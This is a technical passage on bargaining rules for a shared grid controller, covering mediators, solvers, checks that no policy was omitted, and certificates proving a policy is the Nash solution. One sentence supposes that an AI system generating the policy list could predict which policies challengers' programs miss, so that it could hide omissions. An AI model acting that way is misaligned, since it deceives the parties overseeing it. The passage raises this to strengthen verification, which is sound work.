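With three or more parties, it isn't clear what counts as a concession. Endriss compares seven definitions. The strictest requires the new proposal to be better for every other party, and it is the only one that the others can police by checking only their own utilities. But it can leave no party able to concede before they reach agreement. Suppose three regions each ask for the one spare generator, and every possible deal gives it to one of them. The north can't make an offer that is better for both the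 south and the east, so it can't concede. A lottery would help, because the north could offer each of the others a 10% chance. If a concession only has to raise the sum of the others' utilities, someone can always make one until the parties agree, but no single party can check it. Endriss originally claimed that an intermediate definition, better for at least one party and worse for none, could also leave no party able to concede, but later withdrew the counterexample in a correction and left the question open.

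### A mediator with a single draft

A mediator can also write one draft and keep revising it. *Negotiating Complex Contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2003) simulated this with two software agents and a contract of 100 optional clauses, which allows about $10^{30}$ contracts. The mediator added or removed one clause at random, and each agent voted on the new draft. If both accepted, it became the current draft; otherwise the mediator tried a different change.

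When the value of each clause was independent of the others, the agents' total utility averaged 98% of the maximum. When the value of a clause depended on which others were present, the average fell to about 87%, because the process stopped at drafts that no single change could improve for both agents. The agents did better if they sometimes accepted a worse draft early on, which let the search continue past such drafts. But an agent that did this could end up with a much worse result than one that never did. The table shows each agent's result as a share of its best possible contract.

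| | Second agent never gives way | Second agent sometimes gives way |
|---|---|---|
| First agent never gives way | 0.73 and 0.74 | 0.99 and 0.51 |
| First agent sometimes gives way | 0.51 and 0.99 | 0.84 and 0.84 |

Each agent does better by never giving way, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer the result when both are flexible to the result when neither is. Klein and colleagues solved this by making the mediator flexible instead. The agents labelled each vote as strong or weak, and the mediator sometimes kept working on a draft that one of them had rejected. Total utility rose to about 99% of the maximum, although each agent revealed only two bits of information per draft.

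This gave agents a reason to exaggerate. An agent that called all its votes strong got 0.93 against an honest agent's 0.66. To prevent this, the mediator limited how many more times one agent could override the other than be overridden. With a limit of three, honest agents did better than exaggerators, because exaggerators used up their overrides on changes that mattered little to them.

The method suits large problems where the parties can judge a draft but can't describe their utilities. The mediator can also restrict itself to drafts that meet the safety specification. But a negotiation takes hundreds of drafts or more, so software would have to vote on the parties' behalf, and two bits per draft add up over that many drafts. The results are averages from simulations with randomly generated utilities, and they measure the sum of utilities rather than the Nash product. The final draft isn't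 guaranteed to be on the frontier.

If every party must approve each change, the draft can also get stuck at a starting point that favours one party, as training with Nash-MTL can. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) finds the same weakness in earlier methods where a mediator learns only which direction of change each party prefers. Adding up the directions, with equal weight for each party, doesn't fix this. In the battery example, the north always wants more recharging and the south always wants less, so the two directions cancel and the mediator never changes the draft.

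### Sharing the work with a solver

To find the Nash solution, the mediator also needs to know how much each party has gained so far. A solver can combine negotiation with central computation by announcing a policy and having each party reply with a weight $w_i$, equal to one over its gain. The solver then finds the policy with the highest weighted total and announces a new proposal. If no policy has a higher weighted total than the current one under the current one's own weights, the current one is the Nash solution. Reinforcement learning programs can use the same weights, but they have to estimate the gains.

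The solver mustn't jump all the way to the new policy, because it could then switch between two policies forever. In the battery example, suppose the first proposal is never to recharge. The north's weight is then ten times the south's, and the best policy under these weights is to recharge every time. Recharging every time gives the regions equal gains and so equal weights, and the best policy under equal weights is never to recharge.

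Smaller steps prevent this. In round $t$, the solver can keep the current proposal with probability $t/(t+1)$ and mix in the new policy with probability $1/(t+1)$. After 15 rounds, the regions' values are about (5.00, 5.56), almost exactly the Nash solution. Two rounds later they are about (4.79, 5.79), because the solver has overshot and then corrected. These swings shrink as the steps do, and from round 1,000 on, each value stays within 0.005 of its target.

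This procedure is a version of the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard optimisation technique. It reaches the Nash solution under these conditions:

- The parties accept lotteries, so the solver can mix policies.
- The first proposal gives every party a positive gain, and later gains stay above some fixed positive level. The solver can ensure this by shortening any step that would lower the product.
- The steps shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the process can't stall early.
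- The solver finds the best policy for each set of weights, or its errors shrink towards zero.
- The parties keep the same utilities and fallbacks throughout and report their weights honestly.

How much this protects privacy depends on what information the solver already has. If it has a party's utilities, it can compute that party's fallback from a single reply, since $d_i = u_i - 1/w_i$. If it doesn't, the weights alone aren't enough for the weighted solve, so each party could also send its table of utilities, $\rho_i(s,a)$, multiplied by its weight. The solver needs only the sum of these tables, so the parties can hide the individual ones with random numbers that cancel in the total. Each pair of parties agrees on a table of random numbers, which one adds to its submission and the other subtracts. With two parties, this hides their utilities only from the solver, since either party could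 subtract its own table from a published total. Over many rounds, the changing totals may also reveal more than the parties expect.

Hiding the utilities also makes it harder to catch a lie. If the north doubled every weight it reported, the process would end with the controller recharging every time, which would raise the north's value from 5 to about 5.26 and lower the south's.

In some settings, the parties can reach a Nash outcome without a solver. *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (Kanoria, Bayati and colleagues, 2009) studies players who each propose a split of the profit to each of their neighbours, based on both sides' best alternatives. If there is only one Nash solution and it is separated clearly enough from the alternatives, the offers converge to it in polynomial time. *Distributed bargaining in dyadic-exchange networks* (2014) also gives an algorithm that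 uses only local information. In its simulation, wireless devices paired up to share transmission slots and raised the network's capacity by around 16%. But these are deals between pairs, where a player who dislikes one partner can look for another, whereas regions that share one grid controller must all accept the same policy.

### Negotiating the limits and computing the rest

The parties could also negotiate a few important numbers and leave the rest to a formula. *Bargaining Over Bias* tests such an approach for agreements about AI fairness. The stakeholders negotiate a limit on unequal treatment, a weight for harm, and how much accuracy to give up. The proposed protocol, Median-then-Nash, uses medians to narrow the choice and then applies Nash bargaining.

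A median is easy to check and hard to manipulate. Suppose three regions must set a limit on the grid's yearly risk of collapse, and they prefer 0.5%, 1% and 3%. The median is 1%, and the region that wants 3% can't raise it by asking for 10%. A median works for a single number, but whole policies have no natural order from which to take one.

*Bargaining Over Bias* reports a simulation with 20 stakeholders and 150 rounds in which Median-then-Nash scored 4.06 for social welfare and Nash bargaining alone scored 2.54. Median-then-Nash reached agreement in every round, whereas a rule requiring unanimity never did. But the paper defines social welfare as the sum of the stakeholders' satisfaction with the agreement, which puts Nash bargaining at a disadvantage because it maximises a product. The sum can also be higher even if one stakeholder gets very little. Because the stakeholders were simulated,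 the experiment can't show whether real people would accept the median or keep to the deal. The stronger reason to try the protocol on a grid is that the regions could check its first stage themselves without revealing their utilities.

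## How can anyone tell that no important policy was left out?

A bargaining rule can pick only from the list of policies it is given, and an AI system may generate that list. In davidad's draft, the parties' reports cover only the selected policy and the status quo, so the parties couldn't tell from them that a better policy was missing. The draft includes AI services that look for other gaps, but none that looks for missing policies. Some of these services search for surprising events that the world model allows, and others search for outcomes that meet everyone's stated wishes but that people would strongly dislike.

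### What an omission does to each solution

In the storm example, leaving out one action has these effects if the regions can still draw lots among the rest:

| List | Nash | Egalitarian | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.414, 0.552) |
| Without $a_1$ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.364, 0.582) |
| Without $a_2$ | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.514, 0.429) |
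| Without $a_3$ | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.343, 0.343) | (0.3, 0.4) |

Leaving out $a_3$ hurts both regions under every rule. Leaving out $a_2$ helps the north under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, even though $a_2$ gives the north nothing. Without $a_2$, the south's best case falls from 0.8 to 0.5, which lowers the south's fair share. Anyone who prepares the list on the north's behalf therefore has a motive to omit $a_2$.

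The Nash solution doesn't change when $a_2$ is removed, because of one of the axioms that define it. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, required that the solution for a set of options must also be the solution for any smaller set within it that contains that solution. He argued that two rational people who consider a bargain fair should be willing to rule out other bargains in advance. The axiom is usually called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, calls it "contraction independence", because people dispute whether the removed options are irrelevant.

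The axiom protects the parties only if the Nash outcome is on the list. Suppose engineers find a fourth action, $a_4$, worth (0.6, 0.45). Its product is 0.27, so it becomes the Nash solution and the south drops from 0.5 to 0.45. Under the Nash rule, the south therefore has a motive to keep $a_4$ off the list. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's axiom with one that prevents this: new options can't make a party worse off if they leave the other party's best case unchanged. Adding $a_4$ moves their solution to about (0.417, 0.557), which is slightly better for both regions.

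If the parties know everyone's true best case, leaving out a policy can't benefit anyone under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. The rule gives each party the same fraction of its best-case gain, and a missing policy can lower that fraction but never raise it. The egalitarian rule gives the same protection even when the best cases are unknown because, as Kıbrıs explains, no party loses when the set of options grows.

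The lexicographic refinement removes this protection from both rules. Suppose $a_4$ is available but someone leaves out $a_2$ and $a_3$. The highest achievable minimum gain falls from about 0.505 to 0.45, but the refinement then raises the north's gain as far as possible without lowering the south's. The north ends up with 0.6, more than it would get with the full list.

### Limits on what a missing policy could offer

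When the world model is small enough to solve, the parties don't have to trust that the list of policies is complete. Each weighted solve in the method of Forejt and colleagues limits what any policy in the model can achieve, including policies nobody has found. The table shows what the regions can conclude after solving for each region alone, and then after one more solve with weights (4, 3). The lower figure is the best that the policies found so far can achieve, and the upper figure is the most the limits allow.

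| | After weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) | After adding (4, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 0.12 to 0.48 | 0.25 to 0.255 |
| Smallest gain | 0.343 to 0.6 | exactly 0.5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky fraction | 0.5 to 1 | 0.690 to 0.729 |

The figure of 0.255 is the largest value of $u_1u_2$ that the limit $4u_1 + 3u_2 \le 3.5$ allows. It occurs when $4u_1 = 3u_2 = 1.75$, at about (0.44, 0.58).

A missing policy could therefore raise the Nash product by at most 2%, but it could still make a large difference to each region. After three solves, a policy worth (0.44, 0.58) could still exist, and choosing it would give the south 17% more than (0.5, 0.5) and the north 12.5% less. A fourth solve, with weights (3, 5), rules it out and proves that 0.25 is the maximum Nash product. The parties should therefore ask how much each region's outcome could still change, as well as how much the Nash product could rise.

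These limits also expose deliberate omissions. Someone who left out $a_2$ would have to claim that no policy gives the south more than 0.5. That claim is false, so it has no valid proof, and the parties can insist on a proof they can check themselves.

A loose upper limit can still be useful. When twenty batteries share one power station, a program can ignore the station's capacity so that the weighted solve splits into twenty small problems again. The controller has more freedom in this simplified model than in the real one, so the simplified total is still a valid upper limit. In the storm example, if a shortcut like this gave 3.8 instead of 3.5 for the weights (4, 3), the best Nash product would be at most about 0.301, which would still rule out any improvement of more than about 20%.

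If the parties accept lotteries, the list only has to include the corners of the frontier. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) points out that Optimistic Linear Support, another method based on weighted solves, finds only the corners, and that constructing the whole frontier from them isn't simple. This is a problem if the parties want to see the whole frontier, but not if they use a solver that can mix the corners itself.

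### Complete among which policies?

Weighted solves can't find policies in the dents of a frontier, so parties who rule out lotteries need another way to show that nothing is missing. *Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO). It starts with each party's best policy and draws a box around all the outcomes that could be efficient. It then repeatedly uses a search program, the *oracle*, to check whether any policy gives every party more than a chosen point does. If the oracle finds one, IPRO adds it to the list and rules out any outcome that would be better for every party. If the oracle finds none, IPRO rules out every outcome that would give all parties more than the point does.

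In the storm example, suppose IPRO has $a_1$ and $a_2$ on its list and considers only policies that don't randomise. It queries the oracle for a policy that gives both regions more than 0, and the oracle returns $a_3$. Any missing policy must now be within 0.3 of a listed one for each region, down from 0.6. IPRO then queries for a policy that gives the north more than 0 and the south more than 0.5, and then for one that gives the north more than 0.5 and the south more than 0. The oracle finds no such policy either time, so the list is complete.

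However, it is complete only for policies that don't randomise. A lottery that picks $a_3$ with probability 0.8 and $a_2$ otherwise is worth (0.4, 0.56), so if lotteries were allowed, the answer to the first of those two questions would have been yes.

Leaving out policies with memory can matter even more. Röpke and colleagues describe a robot that can collect a package, for a reward of (3, 0), or deliver one, for (0, 3). Without memory or randomness, it can only collect forever or deliver forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, these policies are worth (30, 0) and (0, 30), so every policy on a complete list of such policies has a Nash product of zero. A robot that remembers its last action can alternate, which is worth about (15.8, 14.2). A claim of completeness should therefore name the class of policies it covers.

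The world model sets a further limit. Suppose its builders never included $a_3$, perhaps because nobody told them the crew could repair that line. The solve with weights (4, 3) would then return 2.4, and the parties would have a valid proof that no policy has a Nash product above 0.12. An omission from the model is harder to detect than one from the list, because every computation uses the same incomplete model.

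The number of questions also grows quickly with the number of parties. If the tolerance is a tenth of each party's range, Röpke and colleagues' formula gives a maximum of 19 questions for two parties, 40,951 for five and about 6.5 billion for ten.

The guarantee assumes that the oracle never misses a policy. When the oracle is a reinforcement learning program, it may fail to find a policy that exists, and IPRO will then wrongly rule out part of the box. IPRO corrects the mistake if a later policy turns up in that part. Otherwise, the mistake remains and the guarantee is false.

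Röpke and colleagues tested IPRO with three such oracles, running each five times per task. For each method, they measured the largest gap between any efficient policy and the list the method produced. In a task where a submarine trades treasure against fuel, IPRO missed no efficient policies in any run with two of the oracles. GPI-LS and Envelope, which rely on weights, had average gaps of 5.2 and 28.6 because some efficient policies were in dents. In a mining task designed without dents, GPI-LS and Envelope did best, with gaps of 0.42, compared with 0.54 to 1.11 for IPRO. In a task with four objectives, IPRO's gap ranged from 2.84 to 15.02 depending on the oracle.

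These gaps may be underestimates. The true frontier was not available, so the comparison used the best policies that any method found in any run. A policy that every method missed would not have counted against any of them.

### Sampling and second searches

When a model is too large to solve, the parties can test the program that generated the list of policies. If they fix the list, use the program to generate 300 new policies, and find that none would improve the outcome, they can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the policies it generates would improve it.

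This is evidence about which policies the program usually proposes, but a policy it rarely proposes can still be very valuable. Suppose a controller has to set twenty switches, and only one combination restores power to both regions. A program that tries combinations at random has about a one in a million chance of finding it on each attempt, so 300 attempts will almost certainly miss it. A program built never to propose $a_2$ would also pass the test, however many policies the parties asked for.

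A second, independent program gives better evidence. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many marked fish are in the next catch. The parties can do the same with policies, after grouping those with nearly equal values. If one program finds 40 kinds of efficient policy, the other finds 30, and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

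$$\frac{40 \times 30}{24} = 50.$$

The two lists contain 46 different kinds between them, so about four are probably missing.

The estimate is reliable only if the programs search independently and every kind of policy is equally easy to find. Two copies of one program might return the same 40 kinds, which would suggest that nothing is missing. Programs from different developers can also miss the same policies. In the submarine task, GPI-LS and Envelope use different algorithms, but neither could reach the policies in the dents, so agreement between them would not have been evidence that those policies didn't exist. The parties should choose programs that work in different ways, and preferably each party should supply its own.

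### Letting anyone submit something better

The parties can also publish the proposed outcome and allow time for challenges. Anyone who finds a policy that would change the outcome can submit it, and the parties check its values and its safety before running the bargaining rule again. The challenger doesn't have to explain how they found it.

If the rule would pick a Pareto-optimal outcome from the full list, any omission that changes the outcome leaves at least one party worse off, and that party has a reason to look for the missing policy. For example, the south is worse off when $a_2$ is missing under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and the north is worse off when $a_4$ is missing under the Nash rule.

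The test for a successful challenge has to match the bargaining rule. Suppose the list has only $a_1$ and $a_2$, so the Nash outcome is (0.3, 0.4), and someone submits a policy worth (0.55, 0.2). The product of its gains is 0.11, below the current 0.12, but an equal chance of this policy or $a_2$ would give about (0.28, 0.5), with a product of about 0.14. A submission can improve the Nash outcome whenever its gains, each divided by that party's current gain, add up to more than the number of parties. Here they add up to about 2.33, and there are two parties. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the parties must also accept submissions of policies that nobody wants to deploy, such as $a_2$, if they raise some party's highest possible gain.

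A lack of challenges is only weak evidence that no important policy was left out. Suppose the parties think there is a 50% chance that one is missing, and that each of four parties would independently have a 30% chance of finding it. If none of them submits a missing policy, the chance that there is one falls only to about 19%. It falls less if the party that would benefit lacks the resources to search, and future generations can't search at all.

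To test the challengers, the parties can hide a policy they already know about, such as $a_3$, and see whether anyone finds it. Challengers who miss it would probably miss others too. Finding it is weaker evidence of their ability, because someone who leaves out a policy on purpose can choose one that is harder to find. An AI system that generated the list might also be able to predict which policies the challengers' programs tend to miss.

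Unlike the other checks, an open challenge can reveal an action missing from the world model. An engineer in the north who knows that the crew can repair another line can say so, even if no program could have proposed it. The parties would then have to add the repair to the model and recompute their limits, so the timetable should allow time for that before anyone deploys the controller.

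## How can a party check that the chosen policy is the agreed one?

When the deadline for challenges passes, the operator announces a policy and claims that it is the Nash solution. The north could repeat the computation, but that would take as much computing as the first run, and if it used the same software, it might get the same wrong answer. A *certifying algorithm* makes checking easier by returning a certificate with its answer. A short program can check the certificate, however the answer was found.

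Certificates help even when everyone is honest, because model checkers can make mistakes. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding, and faults in third-party software such as commercial linear-program solvers. When they added certificates to the model checker Storm, the certificates revealed bugs in their own code, which they then fixed.

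### One inequality for each action

The first of the operator's two claims is that the chosen policy gives the parties the stated values. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) uses an occupancy measure to prove claims of this kind. The checker confirms that the measure's expected visits balance in every state and add up to enough utility for each party. With only the policy, the checker would first have to work out its values.

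The second claim is that no other policy is better. For this the certificate contains a positive weight $w_i$ for each party and a number $x(s)$ for each state, which must satisfy the *Bellman inequality* for every state $s$ and action $a$:

$$x(s) \ \ge\ \sum_i w_i\,\rho_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,x(s').$$

If the inequality holds for every state and action, no policy that starts in $s$ can have a weighted total above $x(s)$. The inequality means that $x(s)$ is at least tonight's weighted utility plus the discounted average of $x$ tomorrow. Applying it again on each later evening shows that $x(s)$ is at least the discounted weighted utility the policy has collected so far plus a remainder, which discounting shrinks to zero. Because the inequality holds for every action, the bound also applies to policies that use memory, randomise or were chosen by lottery.

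In the battery example, the weights 1 for the north and 0.9 for the south work with $x = 10$ for a charged battery and $x = 9$ for a flat one:

| Action | Weighted utility tonight | 0.9 times tomorrow's $x$ | Sum | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| release | 1.9 | 8.1 | 10 | 10 |
| hold | 0.9 | 9 | 9.9 | 10 |
| supply | 0.9 | 8.1 | 9 | 9 |
| recharge | 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

So every policy that starts with a charged battery satisfies $u_1 + 0.9\,u_2 \le 10$. The Nash policy, worth 5 to the first region and about 5.56 to the second, reaches exactly 10. Any policy that made one region better off and the other no worse off would have a weighted total above 10, so the Nash policy is Pareto-optimal. The checker needs only one pass over the model, which means testing 300 inequalities for the earlier model with a hundred states and three actions in each.

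The weights must be positive, because a party with a weight of zero can lose value without lowering the total. Baier and colleagues also allow zero weights, but this guarantees only that no policy improves every party's value at once. If the parties accept lotteries, every Pareto-optimal policy has suitable positive weights.

### Proving that the bargaining rule was followed

Many policies are Pareto-optimal, so the parties also need proof that the operator applied the right rule. For the Nash solution, the weights are one over each party's gain. Let $g_i^*$ be party $i$'s gain under the chosen policy and $g_i$ its gain under any other. After subtracting the fallbacks, the certificate must show that with $k$ parties

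$$\sum_{i=1}^k \frac{g_i}{g_i^*} \le k.$$

A geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average of the same non-negative numbers, so for any policy that leaves nobody below their fallback,

$$\Big(\prod_{i=1}^k \frac{g_i}{g_i^*}\Big)^{1/k} \le \ \frac1k \sum_{i=1}^k \frac{g_i}{g_i^*} \ \le\ 1.$$

The other policy's product of gains is therefore no larger than the chosen policy's. The test never rejects a true Nash solution, because if some policy had a sum above $k$, mixing a little of that policy into the chosen one would raise the product.

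In the storm example, the test is $u_1/0.5 + u_2/0.5 \le 2$, which simplifies to $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$. For the three actions, these sums are 0.6, 0.8 and 1, as calculated in the first section. In the battery example, dividing both weights and both values of $x$ by 5 turns the Pareto certificate into a Nash certificate with a limit of 2.

An egalitarian certificate uses weights that add up to one, some of which may be zero. It shows that no policy has a weighted average gain above the chosen policy's smallest gain, so no policy can give every party more than that. The lexicographic refinement needs a certificate for each round. In the earlier example with three regions, the first round's weights are (½, ½, 0), and they prove that the north and south can't both have more than 0.5. In the second round, the gains of the south and east add up to at most 2 under each of the three controllers, so any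 policy that gives the south at least 0.5 gives the east at most 1.5.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution takes more work to check because it depends on each party's best case. In the storm example, suppose the parties have confirmed that their best cases are 0.6 and 0.8. The certificate then has to prove that $3u_1 + 5u_2 \le 4$ for every policy. As before, this limits the common fraction to 20/29, which the chosen lottery achieves.

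But this inequality doesn't test the best cases. If the operator claimed that the south could get 0.9, the rule would return about (0.381, 0.571) instead of (0.414, 0.552), and the same inequality would certify it. For each best case, the parties should ask for a policy that attains it, which rules out exaggeration, and a proof that no policy does better, which rules out understatement. When a fallback restricts the best case, the proof has to include the fallback. For example, if the south must get at least 0.4, the inequality $5u_1 + u_2 \le 3$ shows that the north can get at most 0.52.

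### How much error to allow

Some Nash solutions involve irrational numbers, and solvers round their answers, so an exact certificate may not exist. The parties can instead accept a sum of at most $k(1+\varepsilon)$. The same argument then shows that no policy's geometric mean of gains is more than $1+\varepsilon$ times the chosen policy's.

For the three regions, rounding the Nash lottery to a probability of 0.577 for controller B gives gains of (0.577, 0.423, 1.577). Dividing each region's gain under a controller by its gain under this lottery, then summing over regions, gives about 2.998 for A, 3.0013 for B and 2.68 for C. The largest sum is 0.044% above 3, so the lottery's geometric mean gain is within 0.044% of the best possible. The rounded lottery is much closer to the best than this bound, but the certificate doesn't require knowing the exact solution.

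A small tolerance for the geometric mean can hide a larger loss for one party. With two parties, let $r$ be the ratio of one party's gain at the true Nash solution to its gain under the chosen policy. The other party's ratio is at least $1/r$, because the true solution has at least as large a product. Since the two ratios add up to at most $2(1+\varepsilon)$,

$$r + \frac1r \le 2(1+\varepsilon).$$

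With $\varepsilon = 1\%$, $r$ can be as large as 1.15, so one region might be entitled to 15% more than it gets. To bring this down to about 1%, the parties would have to set $\varepsilon$ near 0.005%.

The operator can also repair an inexact value function. If the Bellman inequality fails by at most $\delta$ anywhere, adding $\delta/(1-\gamma)$ to every $x(s)$ makes it hold everywhere. With a discount factor $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, this raises the limit by 0.01. A Nash certificate for two parties then has a limit of 2.01 instead of 2, so $\varepsilon$ is 0.5%. The values $x(s)$ can come from any solver or a neural network, as long as the checker can go through every state and use exact arithmetic.

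### What certificates cost in practice

Baier and colleagues tested a prototype on models with 184 to 14,727 states and two to five objectives. Since it isn't known in advance whether a set of demands is achievable, the prototype may have to solve two linear programs, one to look for a proof that it is and one to look for a proof that it isn't. Solving a linear program took under two seconds on average for every model, but building one was slower and took up to 72 seconds. Storm solved most of the same problems in less than 0.1 seconds without producing a certificate, but Baier and colleagues expect a more efficient implementation of their method to narrow the gap.

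They also looked for small parts of a model that are enough to prove a claim, which could help people understand a result as well as trust it. For a network protocol with 14,727 states, 0.6% of the states were enough to show that some policy met one set of demands. Finding the smallest such part is hard, and many searches ran out of time after five minutes.

Temporal-logic requests need further proof, because the checker must also be able to trust the step that turns them into target states. In 2025, Baier and colleagues added certificates for this step. The certificate shows that the controller can get between any two states of an end component by marking one state as a hub and giving every other state two numbers. One number falls along a route to the hub, and the other rises along a route out from it. The certificate uses a further set of numbers to show that no larger end component exists.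 For about 88% of 167 test models, certifying the end components added less than 25% to the time needed to find them. The exceptions had many end components or more than 15 million states.

Many of the full temporal-logic computations took at most twice as long with certificates, though a few took much longer. The certificates grow in proportion to the model's size but exponentially with the number of requests. Proving that no policy does better is especially demanding because the certificate must show that certain combinations of requests are impossible in each end component, whereas one suitable group of states is enough to prove that a combination is possible.

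The checker may also have bugs. Chatterjee and colleagues wrote theirs in Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, and proved that it accepts only valid certificates. Their certificates cover one objective at a time, so they suit the best cases used in the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. Once the weights are fixed, the Pareto and Nash tests also have a single objective, so a similar checker could probably handle them.

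Without a discount, the Bellman inequality still proves an upper limit on the chance of reaching a target, but a lower limit needs an extra condition. Suppose a controller can wait forever in one state. The claim that it reaches the target from there with certainty passes the Bellman check even if it is false, because waiting leads back to a state with the same claimed value. Chatterjee and colleagues rule this out by giving states a count that is zero only at the target. Every other state with a positive claimed probability must have an action that agrees with the claimed values and could lead to a state with a lower count.

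The certificate generator certified 396 of 447 test problems, with upper and lower bounds that differed by at most one part in a million. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic often produced invalid certificates, because rounding broke inequalities that must hold exactly. Always rounding in the safe direction and taking smaller steps fixed many of them. With an exact algorithm, producing a certificate usually at most doubled the running time. The verified checker usually finished within 30 seconds on models with up to about a million states, but the certificate generator usually ran out of time on models with more than ten million. The proof of correctness doesn't cover the software that builds the model from its description or reads the files.

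### When lotteries aren't allowed

These weighted certificates don't work for a policy in a dent of the frontier, such as $a_3$ in the earlier variant where it gives each region only 0.3. For such a policy, the operator has to prove that a search missed nothing.

*Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (Jabs, Berg and colleagues, 2025) does this for problems where a program sets many true-or-false variables to meet logical conditions while minimizing several objectives. Each time the solver finds a solution, it adds a condition that any later solution must be better on at least one objective. In the storm variant, after finding $a_1$, it would require the north to get more than 0.6 or the south more than 0. After it has also found $a_3$ and $a_2$ and added their conditions, no action meets all three, which proves that the list of efficient outcomes is complete.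 The parties can then apply the bargaining rule to the list themselves.

The solver records each step of its reasoning for a separate program to check. On 300 problems with two to five objectives, recording the steps slowed three algorithms by an average of 14% to 29%. Checking them took about 19 to 48 times as long as solving, depending on the algorithm. While preparing the experiments, Jabs and colleagues found bugs in both the underlying solver and the proof checker. The test problems had no probabilities or repeated decisions, so someone would have to translate the world model before using the method for controllers.

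### If the world model is wrong

A certificate proves a claim only about the numbers the operator used. If the regions' existing arrangement gives them (0.2, 0.4) but the operator enters fallbacks of zero, the checker will accept (0.5, 0.5) as the Nash solution. With the right fallbacks, action $a_2$ scores about 3.3 in the Nash test, above the limit of 2, so the checker rejects (0.5, 0.5). Each party should therefore run the checker on its own copy of the agreed model, utilities and fallbacks.

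Even then, a sceptic can doubt that anyone could model the real world accurately enough for the proof to matter. A grid depends on weather, ageing equipment and what people do in an emergency, and small errors add up over time. Suppose that for every state and action, the model puts at most a fraction $\eta$ of the probability on the wrong next states. The model and the real grid can then differ by evening $t$ with probability at most $1-(1-\eta)^t$. If a party's utility is between 0 and 1 each evening, the error in its predicted value is at most

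$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big(1-(1-\eta)^t\big) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\eta)}.$$

With $\eta = 1\%$ and a discount factor of 0.9, the prediction is off by about 0.83 out of a possible 10 in the worst case. With a discount factor of 0.99, the worst-case error is about 50 out of 100, which would make the prediction almost useless.

This error can affect the choice of policy twice, because the model may overrate the chosen policy and underrate a better one. Under the egalitarian rule with known fallbacks and a discount factor of 0.9, the chosen policy's smallest gain to any party could be up to 1.65 below the best possible. The Nash rule is more sensitive to the error when a party's gain is small, because the rule depends on proportional changes in gains. A predicted gain of 1 might really be 0.17.

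Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the world model to be exact, but they want it to err on the side of caution where feasible. This works well for safety limits. If the model overstates the risk of grid collapse and the controller still meets the limit in the model, it will also meet the limit on the real grid. But a cautious model isn't enough to show that no other policy is better, because it may underrate the alternatives.

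To deal with this, the checker can use the lowest possible gains for the chosen policy and the highest possible gains for all policies. Suppose each probability in the storm example could be wrong by 0.02. The chosen policy then guarantees each region 0.48, while no policy can give the two more than 1.04 in total. The Nash sum is at most $1.04/0.48$, or about 2.17, so the chosen policy's geometric mean is within about 8.3% of the best, whatever the true probabilities in those ranges. In a larger model, the Bellman inequality has to hold for the most favourable probabilities in each range, and checking this still takes only one pass.

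This answers the sceptic only if the ranges are right. Measuring a probability near one half to within 0.02, with 95% confidence, takes about 2,400 independent observations, and few regions have records of that many similar storms. Engineers would have to justify most ranges from component tests and knowledge of how components fail. No range accounts for a mechanism that the model leaves out, such as ice that jams the switches as well as breaking the lines. The agreement should therefore specify which measurements would show that the model is wrong, and require the operator to compute and certify a new policy when they occur.

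## What does it cost to check one policy against every party's constraints?

The operator can prove that a policy keeps the yearly risk of collapse below 1%, or gives the north power on enough evenings, without considering any other policy. This is much less work than proving that the policy is the Nash solution, which requires comparing it with every alternative. The difference matters because the parties will have to check constraints for every candidate, for every policy in a lottery and after every change to someone's demands.

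### A fixed policy leaves nothing to choose

Suppose twenty regions each want a repair crew to reach them at least once during the winter. A program searching for the best controller may have to track which regions the crew has already visited, which can be any of $2^{20}$ sets. With the hundred states of the earlier model, this gives about 105 million combinations of state and visited regions.

Once the parties fix the controller, the MDP becomes a *Markov chain*, which has only one probability distribution over next states in each state. If the controller has a memory, each state of the chain also includes what the controller remembers. A controller that rotates through four routes needs four memory values, so its chain has 400 states. Let $x_s$ be the chance of ever reaching the north from state $s$. It is 1 in the north's target states and 0 in states from which the crew can't get there.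 Everywhere else,

$$x_s = \sum_{s'} P(s,s')\,x_{s'},$$

where $P(s,s')$ is the chain's probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. This is a system of at most 400 linear equations. The checker doesn't need to track visits to the other regions, because this controller takes no account of them. Twenty regions need twenty such systems, so the cost grows in proportion to the number of constraints.

Forejt and colleagues define a policy as satisfying a list of constraints exactly when it satisfies each one, so the checker can treat the constraints separately. A search for a policy can't treat them separately. In the storm example, $a_1$ gives the north 0.6 and $a_2$ gives the south 0.8, but no policy does both.

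The saving is smaller if the controller stores every visit, since its chain may have all 105 million states. The saving disappears if the parties want a 90% chance that the crew reaches all twenty regions in the same winter, because the checker must again track the combinations of visited regions. Checking each region separately takes less computation and may be enough. If each region has at most a 0.5% chance of being missed, the chance that the crew misses any of them is at most 10%.

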